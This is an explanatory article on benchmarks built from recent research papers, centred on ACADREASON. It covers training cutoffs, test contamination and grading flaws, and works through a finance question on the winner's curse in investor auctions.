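# Recent journal articles as unseen test material for language-model reasoning

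## Why benchmark builders use recent papers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. A question that has been online for years may be in that text along with its answer, in which case a correct response is little evidence of reasoning. Since 2025, several groups have tried to avoid this problem by writing questions from research papers too new for the models to have learned from. Most of this work concerns mathematics, but *ACADREASON* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) has 50 questions from mathematics, philosophy, computer science, law and economics.

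### How a language model learns, and where its knowledge stops

In training, a language model's basic task is to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's guesses are close to random. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that likely words such as "right" or "around" come up more often. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. In post-training, the developer refines it with selected examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Test questions can inadvertently enter the training material at either stage.

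*First Proof* (2026), a paper on testing models with research mathematics, defines a model's training cutoff as the last date from which web data went into its training. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for that model, which was released on 1 September 2026. A paper first made public in August 2026 therefore falls after the model's cutoff, even though it came out before the model. Outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's stated date, because few developers disclose what they train on.

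Held-out material is test material that was not used to train the model being tested. Contamination is the model's exposure to test questions, answers or close equivalents, in training or during the test.

### What exposure does to a score

A language model can reproduce some of its training text word for word, even if its weights contain no copies of that text, as OpenAI notes in its explanation of training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of this using a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification code. OpenAI compares this to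 giving students the problems and solutions before a test. They may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows more clearly how many points exposure can add to a score. The researchers gave a base model several solved examples and one test question, let it keep generating text past its answer, and compared that text with the rest of the test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further test questions in their original order, with the correct answers and, in one case, the original's misspelling "examble". It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Its ordinary GSM8K score of 91.21 fell to 17.21 when the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong.

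The lower figure is not an estimate of the model's real ability, since the model might have solved many of those questions unaided, and the 91.21 doesn't show how many. Exposure also varies widely between models, which makes comparisons less reliable. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE had the best average of four base models before the adjustment and the worst after it, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

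### Four reasons for turning to the literature

Exam-style benchmarks had stopped telling strong models apart. According to *Soohak* (2026), models got less than 10% right on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, when these were new. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, which covers undergraduate subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are too high to separate strong models. *LemmaBench* (2026) describes the early mathematics sets as both "largely saturated and exposed to contamination". Each fault makes the other harder to judge, because a score of 90% could be mostly skill or mostly recall. The OPPO team also cites the saturation of older tests as its motive.

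Benchmark builders also expected research questions to be hard, since answering them took specialists real work. This is now a weaker reason to use them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EternalMath*, reported a best score of 49.4% on problems from recent mathematics papers, after discarding every problem that all the models in their screening could solve. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe MathArena, a platform whose current tests all come from recent papers. The top score on MathArena rose in one year from a little under 20%, by GPT-5, to 80.6%, by GPT-6.1 Sol. In August 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues had to change how they choose questions, giving more weight to open problems that a new paper had just settled. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025), in *RealMath*, wanted questions typical of what working mathematicians deal with and did not rely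 on difficulty. They accepted that the best model, OpenAI's o3, already answered 49.1% of the questions from mathematics papers.

The third attraction is that the paper supplies the answer. A builder can take a theorem that ends in a formula, hide the formula and ask for it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about orderings of the numbers 1 to *n*. It counts the orderings that are "shallow" (a technical condition), never have three numbers increasing from left to right, and are symmetric, meaning that the first and last numbers add up to *n* + 1, as do the second and second-last, and so on. For even *n*, there are *n*²/4 + 1 such orderings. The model has to give this formula, and a program can check its reply.

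Even this small step can go wrong. The printed question omits the word "shallow", and without it the formula is wrong. For *n* = 4, the formula gives five orderings, but six meet the remaining conditions: 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. The missing condition excludes 3412. The models also received the text that precedes the theorem, which may have supplied the missing condition.

Builders also count on the answer having been reviewed, though the amount of checking varies from a journal referee's approval to no outside check at all. Ma and colleagues took only papers from leading peer-reviewed journals and vetted preprints (papers posted publicly before formal publication). Experts who worked through 100 of the resulting problems from scratch agreed with the answer in 98% of cases. Zhang and colleagues used arXiv, the public preprint repository, because using only reviewed papers would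 have reduced variety too much. They concede that arXiv papers have not necessarily been peer reviewed and may contain errors.

Finally, new papers keep arriving, so builders can in principle test each new model on papers that appeared after its training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues obtained 633 usable questions from about 9,000 papers and expected more than 70 new ones a month. MathArena issues a new edition of its final-answer test monthly and retires each edition after three months. An edition costs about $100 in model use and takes a day of human checking, but the team still skipped July 2026 for lack of funds. A builder who writes only one set of questions doesn't benefit from the supply of new papers, and the set starts to become outdated as soon as it is released.

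### Exams and commissioned questions

Exams are the easiest source of test questions. They come in large numbers with official answers, and often with human results for comparison. Their weakness is that students and teachers have copied and discussed the questions online for years.

The other alternative is to pay experts to write questions that have never appeared anywhere. The largest such effort is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, drawn by a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship. A question went to expert review only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and the reviewers cut these to 2,500, not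 counting a private set that the organisers held back.

The models' early scores were therefore low partly by design, as the organisers acknowledge. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. By August 2026, the highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5.

Ma and colleagues object that this approach is expensive and slow, that it favours isolated puzzles over the connected problems of real research, and that the questions can enter training data as soon as they are public. The last objection applies equally to any fixed set of questions from papers. Newly written questions also have no published proof behind them, so the correctness of their answers depends entirely on the contributor and the reviewers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically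 impossible. Those 99 were text-only, multi-step reasoning problems, so the error rate may not hold for the whole exam, but it is high for a test with two rounds of expert review.

Commissioned questions have one clear advantage over questions from papers, which is that no public page contains the answer at launch if contributors kept to the rules. A question from a paper always has such a page, so whether the model could have seen the answer depends on when the page appeared and whether the model can access it.

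### The argument in six premises

The case for reading a high score on such a benchmark as evidence of reasoning rests on six premises:

1. The source paper became public after the model's training data ended.
2. Nothing equivalent to the question and its answer was in the training data.
3. The model cannot look up the source during the test.
4. A correct answer therefore requires reasoning.
5. The reference answer, which the builder takes from the paper and graders compare with the response, is right, and so is the grading.
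6. The total over several disciplines represents reasoning in general.

An invented example, much easier than a real research question, shows what each premise contributes. Suppose an economics journal publishes a paper in September 2026 about a seller who faces one buyer and may name only one price. The most the buyer will pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 60 euros. At price *p*, the chance of a sale is (60 − *p*)/60, so average income is *p*(60 − *p*)/60. The paper proves that this is largest at a price of 30 euros. A benchmark builder turns the result into a question, and a model with a training cutoff of June 2026 correctly answers "30".

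Suppose the economists had posted the paper as a working paper in March 2025. Premise 1 would then fail, and the point may reward recall of the paper itself. If the paper was new in September but an old set of lecture notes solves the same problem for a landowner selling a fishing permit, premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails, and checking the paper's date would not reveal the overlap. If the model has web search and copies the number from the paper's abstract, premise 3 fails. The point then measures the ability to find information, which is a useful but different skill. Dekoninck and colleagues cut their models off from the internet during the test for this reason.

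Premise 4 can fail even when the first three hold. A model might answer 30 because it is halfway between 0 and 60, and halfway is often right in problems of this type. Changing the range of the buyer's limit to between 20 and 60 euros exposes this shortcut, because the best price is still 30 but the halfway point is 40. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish three ways to reach a correct answer: reproducing text from training almost exactly, relying on associations learned from it, and searching through intermediate steps until they connect question and answer. Only the last is reasoning in their sense, but a model could produce the answer "30" in any of the three ways. The "therefore" in premise 4 does not follow from the earlier premises, since a model that did not retrieve the answer may still have made a lucky guess or relied on a familiar pattern.

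If any of premises 1 to 4 fails, a model looks better at reasoning than it is. An error in the reference answer can make it look worse. If the builder miscopies the result as 40, a model that does the calculation loses the point, and one that guesses the midpoint of the wrong range gains it. Faulty grading has the same effect and is common enough to matter. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, it found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. These tasks were more likely to have such faults because OpenAI had picked ones that a strong model struggled with.

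Premise 6 concerns the total score. Suppose the benchmark has ten questions in each of five disciplines, and that every point is sound. One model solves all the questions in economics and mathematics and none in philosophy, law or computer science. Another solves four in each discipline. Both score 40%, even though the first would be useless to a lawyer and the second would get most of an economist's questions wrong.

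## How ACADREASON turns papers into questions

A team at the Chinese phone maker OPPO built *ACADREASON* by hand. Annotators with university training in the subject wrote all 50 questions, their answers and the grading criteria.

### From 430 papers to 50 questions

The team first collected 430 papers based on publication date and the standing of the journal or conference. Ten experts covering the five disciplines then kept about one in nine. A paper had to come from a leading venue, have appeared between 2023 and 2025, and be purely theoretical, which ruled out empirical studies and reviews. The final set includes articles from the *Harvard Law Review* and the *American Economic Review*, and papers from SODA, a leading conference on algorithms.

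The team gives difficulty and quality as its reasons for these rules. Restricting the set to theory also helps because a model can in principle work out a theorem from its assumptions, but it can't work out what people answered in a survey by reasoning alone. The experts don't seem to have applied the restriction to theory strictly, since the philosophy papers include *Pig-feast democracy in West Papua*, from the journal *American Ethnologist*.

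The annotators, who held or were studying for a master's degree or doctorate, read each paper in full and wrote one question on its main contribution. The question had to make sense without the paper, so it includes only the background a solver needs. The annotators also wrote a reference answer that goes through the definitions, intermediate steps and conclusion, and adds nothing from outside the paper. They then used this answer to draw up a checklist. Each item is a single step or fact that a response either contains or lacks, and the items are meant to be independent of each other.

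Each question also has three hints. One gives background from the paper's introduction, another defines its key terms, and the last describes its method. Models don't see the hints in the ordinary test, but the team used them in a separate experiment.

Three experts in the field then checked whether each question had clear limits, contained all the information needed, and followed the norms of the discipline. The team doesn't report how many questions the experts rejected, or whether anyone tried to solve the questions without seeing the answers, as experts did for a sample of the EternalMath problems.

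The team wanted one question per paper, with a reference answer covering everything the paper contributes. A question that calls for all of that has to be very long or very vague. The annotators' instructions forbid open-ended questions and questions that break up into parts, but the examples in *ACADREASON* include both.

The mathematics example is one of the long questions. It is about a device that sorts lists of numbers. The solver must determine which lists the device can sort, how many there are, how to find the lists that lead to a given output, and what changes when several devices work in parallel, "with rigorous proofs throughout". This is a lot of work, but the tasks are clear.

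The philosophy example reads, in full, "Why shared moral understanding is important?" The reference answer, which follows the source paper, is that people who justify themselves to each other aim at a shared understanding, and that an apology should reflect a shared understanding of the wrong. Two of the five checklist items are about apologies. A good essay on why juries or friends need to understand moral questions together would miss both and could not match the reference answer. The second and third items also overlap. The second covers the aim of justification, and the third requires only some content on shared understanding in justification, so any response that meets the second also meets the third.

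The law example, about people who count as citizens on paper but whom no country accepts, goes further. One checklist item requires the response to propose both a maximum time for processing naturalisation and "cross-border nationality verification centers". Nothing in the question leads to those centres in particular, so a solver would propose them only by knowing the article or happening to have the same idea.

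### The two scores

A second language model, GPT-5 mini, grades each response in two ways. For the pass rate, a response to question *q* gets *s*(*q*) = 1 if it contains all the information in the reference answer and contradicts none of it, and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the percentage of questions with a 1:

pass rate = 100 × [*s*(1) + *s*(2) + … + *s*(50)] / 50

For the checklist score, the grader gives each checklist item 1 or 0 separately, with no credit for an item that the response only partly meets:

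checklist score = 100 × (number of items met) / (number of items in the benchmark)

One of the team's law questions shows how far the checklist score and the pass rate can differ. It concerns the misuse of the word "counterfeit" in disputes over design patents, which protect a product's appearance. GPT-5 pointed out the legal error and its effect on the courts. It did not refute the suggestion that products that infringe design patents are unsafe, and it missed the lobbying strategy that, according to the source paper, caused the confusion. It therefore met two of the four checklist items, which earns partial credit in the checklist score but none in the pass rate.

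The formula printed in *ACADREASON* can't be the one used to calculate the checklist scores. It assumes five items per question, or 250 in total, so every score would be a multiple of 0.4, and GPT-5's score of 40.5 is not. The paper says elsewhere that the checklists vary in length, and GPT-5's scores in the separate disciplines fit a total of 395 items, of which it met 160. All items count equally, so questions with longer checklists have more influence on the score. The pass rate doesn't have this problem, since each question is worth two percentage points.

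### A finance question, worked through

One of the economics questions comes from an article on why a large group of well-informed investors can make poor decisions. The *Journal of Finance* published it in 2023, but Axelson and Makarov (2015) had already set out the argument in a draft, *Informational Black Holes in Financial Markets*.

An entrepreneur needs money for a project that is either good or bad. Nobody knows which, but each of *N* investors has some private evidence, which economists call a signal. The investors compete in an auction for the right to finance the project. As Axelson and Makarov (2017) explain in a later draft, the winner learns that everyone else was more pessimistic, a discouraging discovery known as the "winner's curse". Investors with only mildly encouraging evidence expect to regret winning, so they stay out or bid nothing. Their evidence is then lost, which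 is the "black hole" of the title.

The benchmark question states that the project goes ahead if at least one investor takes part. It asks the solver to do three things:

- prove that there is a unique threshold, such that investors take part only if their signal is at least that good, and explain why;
- find the probability distribution of the number of participants when *N* becomes very large, for good and for bad projects;
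- derive a formula for τ (tau), the average number of participants that a bad project attracts in a very large market.

The formula may use three quantities. The first, π, is the probability that the project is good before anyone looks at the evidence. The second, *b*, is the probability of being good at which the project just breaks even. (These appear in the question as π₀ and π⋆.) The third, λ (lambda), measures how informative the best possible signal is. If λ = 4, that signal is four times as likely with a good project as with a bad one.

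The solution starts with an investor whose signal is exactly at the threshold *s*. Anyone else who takes part has a better signal and outbids this investor. The investor therefore wins only when all the other *N* − 1 signals are below *s*, and in that case the project must just break even. If it did better, investors with slightly worse signals would also take part.

Bayes' rule turns this into an equation. Let *L* be the number of times likelier the signal *s* is with a good project than with a bad one. Let *G* and *B* be the chances that a single investor's signal is below *s* when the project is good and when it is bad. Then the odds that the project is good, given everything the lone participant knows, must equal the break-even odds:

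π/(1 − π) × *L* × (*G*/*B*)ᴺ⁻¹ = *b*/(1 − *b*)

The first factor is the odds before any evidence, the second is the investor's own signal, and the third is the bad news that all the others stayed out. Under the question's assumption that better signals always point more strongly to a good project, both *L* and *G*/*B* rise with *s*. The left side can therefore equal the right side at only one value of *s*, which proves that there is at most one threshold.

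For the threshold to exist, the left side must also be large enough at the best possible signal, meaning that this signal alone must justify investing. Axelson and Makarov assume this, but the benchmark question omits it. Suppose λ is 1.5, the project has a 20% chance of being good, and it needs a 50% chance to break even. Even the best signal raises the chance to only 27%, so nobody invests and there is no threshold. The gap is small, and a strong solver would probably supply the missing assumption. The RealMath question has the same kind of error, since it omits the word "shallow".

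When *N* is very large, the winner's curse is severe and the threshold moves close to the best possible signal, where *L* is almost λ. Each investor takes part with a probability of about τ/*N* if the project is bad, and λτ/*N* if it is good. With many independent investors who each have a tiny chance of taking part, the number of participants follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. Its mean is τ for a bad project and λτ for a good one. The probability that nobody takes part is exp(−τ) for a bad project and exp(−λτ) for a good one, where exp(*x*) stands for *e* to the power *x*. These are also the values that *B*ᴺ⁻¹ and *G*ᴺ⁻¹ approach, so the equation becomes

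π/(1 − π) × λ × exp(−(λ − 1)τ) = *b*/(1 − *b*)

and solving for τ gives

τ = ln[λπ(1 − *b*) / ((1 − π) × *b*)] / (λ − 1)

The appendix of a draft by Axelson and Makarov (2016) contains the same result in different notation. They write it in terms of the expected profit on a good project and the expected loss on a bad one. The ratio of profit to loss equals (1 − *b*)/*b*, and substituting this makes the two formulas identical.

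If λ = 4 and both π and *b* are 0.5, then τ = (ln 4)/3, or about 0.46. The auction finances a good project with probability 1 − exp(−1.85), about 0.84, and a bad one with probability 1 − exp(−0.46), about 0.37, even though someone who could see all the signals in a market this large would know for certain which kind of project it was.

The drafts also describe a second equilibrium, which survives if bidding is free but bids must go up in fixed steps. In a very large market, the project then goes ahead only if at least two investors have signals above a somewhat lower threshold. The corresponding constant has λ² in place of λ inside the logarithm, so with these numbers it is 0.92, exactly twice the value for the first equilibrium. The question's statement that one participant is enough rules out this second equilibrium. A solver who missed that statement could get the wrong answer despite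 otherwise correct mathematics.

The grading of this question is less demanding than the question itself. *ACADREASON* prints four of the checklist items:

1. define the equilibrium and explain how the winner's curse creates a threshold;
2. prove that the threshold exists and is unique, using the break-even condition;
3. define τ as the limit of *N* times the probability that an investor takes part in a bad project;
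4. give the two Poisson distributions, with means λτ and τ.

The third item repeats a definition already in the question, so a model can satisfy it by copying. None of the four items requires the formula for τ, which is the hardest part to get right and the easiest to check. The printed reference answer doesn't include the formula either; it contains only the statement that τ "can be expressed as a function of" the three quantities. The team shortened its examples for print, so the formula may be in the full answer or in a later checklist item. If it isn't, a model could get τ wrong and still receive full marks.

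The methodology hint for this question, by contrast, reveals the most important step, which is that the investor at the threshold must break even as the only participant. The remaining work is mostly algebra.

### Results in October 2025

The team gave each model the question and an instruction to provide a "precise and detailed response". These are the results for models working without web search:

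| Model (developer) | Pass rate | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 16 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 6 | 20.3 or 30.4 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 6 | 20.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 4 | 33.4 |
| GPT-oss (OpenAI) | 4 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 2 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 2 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2 | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 24.7 |
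| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0 | 21.0 |

Qwen3 has two checklist scores because two of the paper's tables give different figures. In the main results table, Qwen3's figures match Kimi K2's in every discipline, which looks like a copying error. The table for the hint experiment gives Qwen3 a score of 30.4.

GPT-5 passed eight questions, and no other model passed more than three. The differences among the other ten are too small to rank them by pass rate, since two more correct answers would have moved a model from near the bottom of the table to second place. The checklist scores separate them better. OpenAI's o3 passed only two questions but met a third of the checklist items, while Kimi K2 passed three and met a fifth. Some of this partial credit is easy to earn, though. The first item for the philosophy question requires only that the response include content related to sharing moral understanding,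 as almost any reply would.

Agents, which can search the web, did better, with a best pass rate of 34.

No results for newer models seem to have appeared. In August 2026 the *ACADREASON* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, still listed none. Current models would probably score far higher than those above. On MathArena, where GPT-5 had a similar score, the best result roughly quadrupled within a year. Models may have improved faster at mathematics than at law or philosophy, so the MathArena gain can't be used to estimate current scores on *ACADREASON*, but its 2025 scores no longer show what models are unable to do.

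### Other benchmarks built from papers

The main choice in designing such a test is whether to let the model see the paper. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) give it the whole text in *Not Search, but Scan*. Their benchmark, ScholScan, has 1,800 questions on 715 papers from 13 natural sciences, and the model must scan each paper for errors. In PaperBench, which the OPPO team discusses as a forerunner, models must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing and running code.

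*ACADREASON* withholds the paper and requires the model to work out its contents. A model that saw the paper in training could therefore gain a great deal, whereas it would gain relatively little if the test supplied the paper. The OPPO team's approach also takes a lot of expert time, since someone has to write out a complete solution for every paper, and this may be why it has 50 questions and ScholScan has 1,800. Its advantage is breadth, since it covers law, economics and philosophy, which ScholScan does not.

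### What the team wanted recent papers for

*ACADREASON* never mentions contamination. The team did not compare its papers' dates with the models' training cutoffs, and it reports no test of whether a model already knew a paper. It wanted recent papers because it thought earlier benchmarks lacked "professional rigor, timeliness, and complexity", and it treats a recent date as a sign of quality and difficulty. The abstract in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, gives the same scores and doesn't mention contamination either.

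The team also says it wants to measure how well models "acquire and reason over academic knowledge", not reasoning alone, and it lets them use whatever they already know. It attributes the low scores of models without web search partly to their lack of up-to-date academic knowledge. On this view, a model that remembered the source paper from training would deserve its points.

A reader who treats the score as a measure of reasoning is therefore assuming premises 1 and 2, that the training data contained neither the papers nor anything equivalent to them. The OPPO team does not claim either premise. Whether they hold depends first of all on when each paper became public.

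## Publication dates, first public appearance and training cutoffs

Premise 1 holds if the source paper became public after the model's training data ended. Often neither the paper's journal issue date nor the developer's stated cutoff for the model is the right date to use in this comparison, though both are quick to look up.

Whether a model could have seen a paper's result in training depends on when the result first became public and on the date of the newest training material. The first public appearance is often a preprint or working paper. The stated cutoff is only the developer's account of the newest training material, so researchers also estimate an effective cutoff. They ask the model about events from successive months and look for the point at which its answers get much worse.

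Whether the finance paper about investors in an auction counts as unseen by GPT-4o depends on which date is used. The *Journal of Finance* published it in December 2023, after the model's October 2023 cutoff, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) attributes to OpenAI. But the 2016 draft with the formula for τ had by then been public for about seven years.

### How long results circulate before publication

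Economists often circulate their results for years as working papers, which they post on their own pages, on SSRN (a public repository used mainly in the social sciences and law), or in the series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, built a benchmark from this series. They used NBER records to find working papers from 1991 to 2025 that later appeared in one of eight leading economics and finance journals. They found 5,006, and a version of each was public before the journal published it.

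The economics papers that *ACADREASON* lists come from two of those eight journals. Of the 2,595 empirical papers left after Lee and colleagues narrowed their collection, 751 were from the *American Economic Review* and 255 from the *Journal of Finance*. These figures show that articles in both journals commonly start as working papers, but not what share do, because the collection contains only articles that did. Even the NBER date may be too late, since authors can post or present a draft before the NBER issues it.

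Lee and colleagues wanted papers that were probably too new for the models to have seen in training, so they selected working papers that the NBER had issued after 31 August 2025 and ignored the journal date. Selecting by journal date could have let in results that had been public for years.

In mathematics and computer science, authors usually post a paper on arXiv around the time they submit it, and sometimes earlier. The delay before publication depends on how long reviewing takes. It is about half a year for SODA, an algorithms conference with summer submissions and a January meeting, and often a year or more for mathematics journals. Papers on arXiv do reach training data. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) picked out 40 from the training data of OLMo 2, one of the few capable models whose developers publish that data. They couldn't have done the same for DeepSeek, Llama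 or Qwen, whose developers release the models' weights but not their training data.

Legal scholars often post drafts on SSRN while still submitting them to law reviews, so an article can be public before any journal has accepted it. The publication date can also be unclear. *ACADREASON* lists one *Harvard Law Review* article only as "accepted" for 2025, and a mathematics paper as "online first" in 2024, with no issue number.

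Habits of posting drafts vary more in philosophy. Some authors put drafts on their own pages or on PhilArchive, an open archive for the field. Others wait until a journal accepts the paper, partly because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote it. The paper may then first appear on the journal's website, usually some time before the printed issue. PhilArchive also helps little in dating the *ACADREASON* set, since three of the five papers listed under philosophy come from anthropology journals.

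Test builders can look up when each paper first appeared. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, did this for a test based on biomedical studies. They started with 404,019 records that the medical database PubMed had made public between July and September 2026, and searched preprint servers and publishers' sites for earlier versions. They excluded 95 candidate papers because a preprint had come out earlier. They also found wrong dates in research databases, such as records that gave 1 January 2026 only because information was missing.

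### What a stated cutoff covers

Developers state cutoffs to tell users how current a model is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that developers don't offer them as a guarantee that later material is unseen. The date may cover only pre-training, in which case post-training data collected later gives the model some newer information.

A model's cutoff dates can be far apart. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives two cutoffs for the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, September 2025 for pre-training and May 2026 for post-training. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a cutoff of February 2025 for "general and reliable knowledge" and July 2025 for the full training data. A test builder who used the February date would treat papers from the next five months as unseen, although they may have been in the training data.

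*Beyond Passing Tests* found no developer-stated training cutoffs for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot AI. However, Li, Karim and Gensbigler list developer-published cutoffs for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (December 2025) and Qwen3.8 27B (September 2025). A benchmark should not depend on a stated cutoff if researchers can't agree on whether it exists.

Asking the model doesn't help either. GPT-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gives its own cutoff as September 2021.

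The safest date to use is the model's release, because nothing first published after that can have been in the original training data. The main exception is that developers sometimes add newer facts to the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. The release date is a less certain limit for models that users can reach only through a developer's servers, because the developer can update the model later. Using release dates also rules out several months of papers that the test's builder could otherwise use. The supply is already small, since leading models now have cutoffs in mid-2026 and only a few months' worth of papers are newer than their training data.

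### Measuring what a model knows

*Dated Data* (2024), an early study of effective cutoffs, looked at cases in which a developer names the exact version of a source, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a certain month. The models' knowledge often matched a much older version. One cause was that the developers' software had failed to remove older near-copies of the same pages from the training sets. Another was that a collection of web pages from a given month includes many pages that are years out of date.

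Later studies test knowledge of events. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week. Each answer had to be unpredictable before the event, such as the name of the person shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another model graded the responses from 0 to 2, and an algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score fell sharply.

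In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 about financial facts, such as an interest rate decision or the path of a share price. They fitted each model's monthly results with a line that starts level, slopes down and then becomes level again. Their effective cutoff is the first month at the lower level, so an effective cutoff of June means that the model still had some knowledge of May.

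| Model | Stated cutoff | Effective cutoff | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | June or July 2024 | September 2023 | news |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | July 2024 | news |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024 | news |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | January 2025 | news |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (all training data: July 2025) | February 2025 | finance |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | finance |
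| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | finance |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | finance |

The sources disagree about two of the stated training cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024 for GPT-oss, while *Beyond Passing Tests* gives June. Pęzik and colleagues also give July 2025 for Kimi K2, but the review found no stated cutoff for any model from its developer, Moonshot AI.

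Papers published after a model's effective cutoff are not necessarily safe to use if its stated cutoff is later. GPT-oss scored an average of 0.72 on news from before September 2023 and 0.19 on later news, so it still knew something about the later period. A clearer example is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy on financial questions fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and stayed low, although Anthropic says the training data ran for another five months. Those months barely affected its scores, perhaps because people write about an event for years and little of that writing existed when the training data ended.

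A model that remembers little about a period may still remember a particular paper from it. The tests measure the average over many facts, and the training data could have included that paper in several versions, or as part of a specialised collection that the developer added late. The model may remember little of most other papers from the period, in which case such faint exposure hardly matters for them.

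An effective cutoff later than the stated one is a more serious problem, because it suggests that the developer's date is wrong or incomplete. The evidence is strongest for GPT-6 Astra. *FinCutBench* repeated the estimate 1,000 times with different samples of questions and almost always got June 2026, which implies some knowledge of May, after the stated cutoff of 30 April. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the repeated estimates ranged from March to June. March would fit the stated cutoff of 16 February, so the four-month gap in the table may be too large.

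*FinCutBench* puts the effective cutoffs of two other models six months after the dates listed in *BioStudyBench*, at June 2026 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and March 2026 for Qwen3.8 27B. For economic and policy news, DeepSeek's effective cutoff was even later, in August 2026. The *BioStudyBench* papers date from July to September 2026, so some of them may not have been new to DeepSeek, despite the care taken over publication dates.

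The measured cutoff also depends on the subject. Claude Haiku 5.5 had an effective cutoff of March 2026 for the movements of whole markets, June for industry news, and August for economic and policy news. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models a date and asked each of them 20 times how the market had moved afterwards. The effective cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, recall stopped exactly at Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023. On the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's scores had already dropped in February and September 2023. If news and market data give different dates for one model, neither date shows when its knowledge of mathematics or law journals ends. A test builder would need dated questions about papers in the same field.

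### ACADREASON's papers against the models' cutoffs

*ACADREASON* names 20 of its 50 source papers. The table below lists eight of them, covering all five disciplines. Most of the publication months are inferred from the issue numbers given in the benchmark's paper. A paper may have been public before a journal or conference published it, so its publication date is the latest possible date of first appearance. "Possibly" means that the paper was published after the cutoff but an earlier version may have been public before it.

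| Paper | Discipline | First public appearance | Journal or conference date | Public before June 2024 (GPT-4.1, GPT-oss)? | Public before January 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Informational Black Holes in Financial Markets* | economics | 2015 or earlier | December 2023 | yes | yes |
| *Algebraic Geometry codes in the sum-rank metric* | mathematics | May 2024 or earlier | May 2024 | yes | yes |
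| *Moral Understanding Between You and Me* | philosophy | summer 2024 or earlier | summer 2024 | possibly | yes |
| *Universal Perfect Samplers for Incremental Streams* | computer science | January 2025 or earlier | January 2025 (SODA) | possibly | possibly |
| *Human Rights Obligations in Maritime Search and Rescue* | law | January 2025 or earlier | January 2025 | possibly | possibly |
| *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets* | economics | February 2025 or earlier | February 2025 | possibly | possibly |
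| *The Law and Lawlessness of U.S. Immigration Detention* | law | March 2025 or earlier | March 2025 | possibly | possibly |
| *Once more, without feeling* | philosophy | July 2025 or earlier | July 2025 | possibly | possibly |

At least two of the eight papers were public before the training cutoff of GPT-4.1 and GPT-oss, and at least three were public before Claude Sonnet 4's. Two more came out in January 2025, the month of Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff. In the full list of 20, at least five papers were public before June 2024 and at least seven before January 2025. Another seven, including all five SODA papers, appeared in January 2025.

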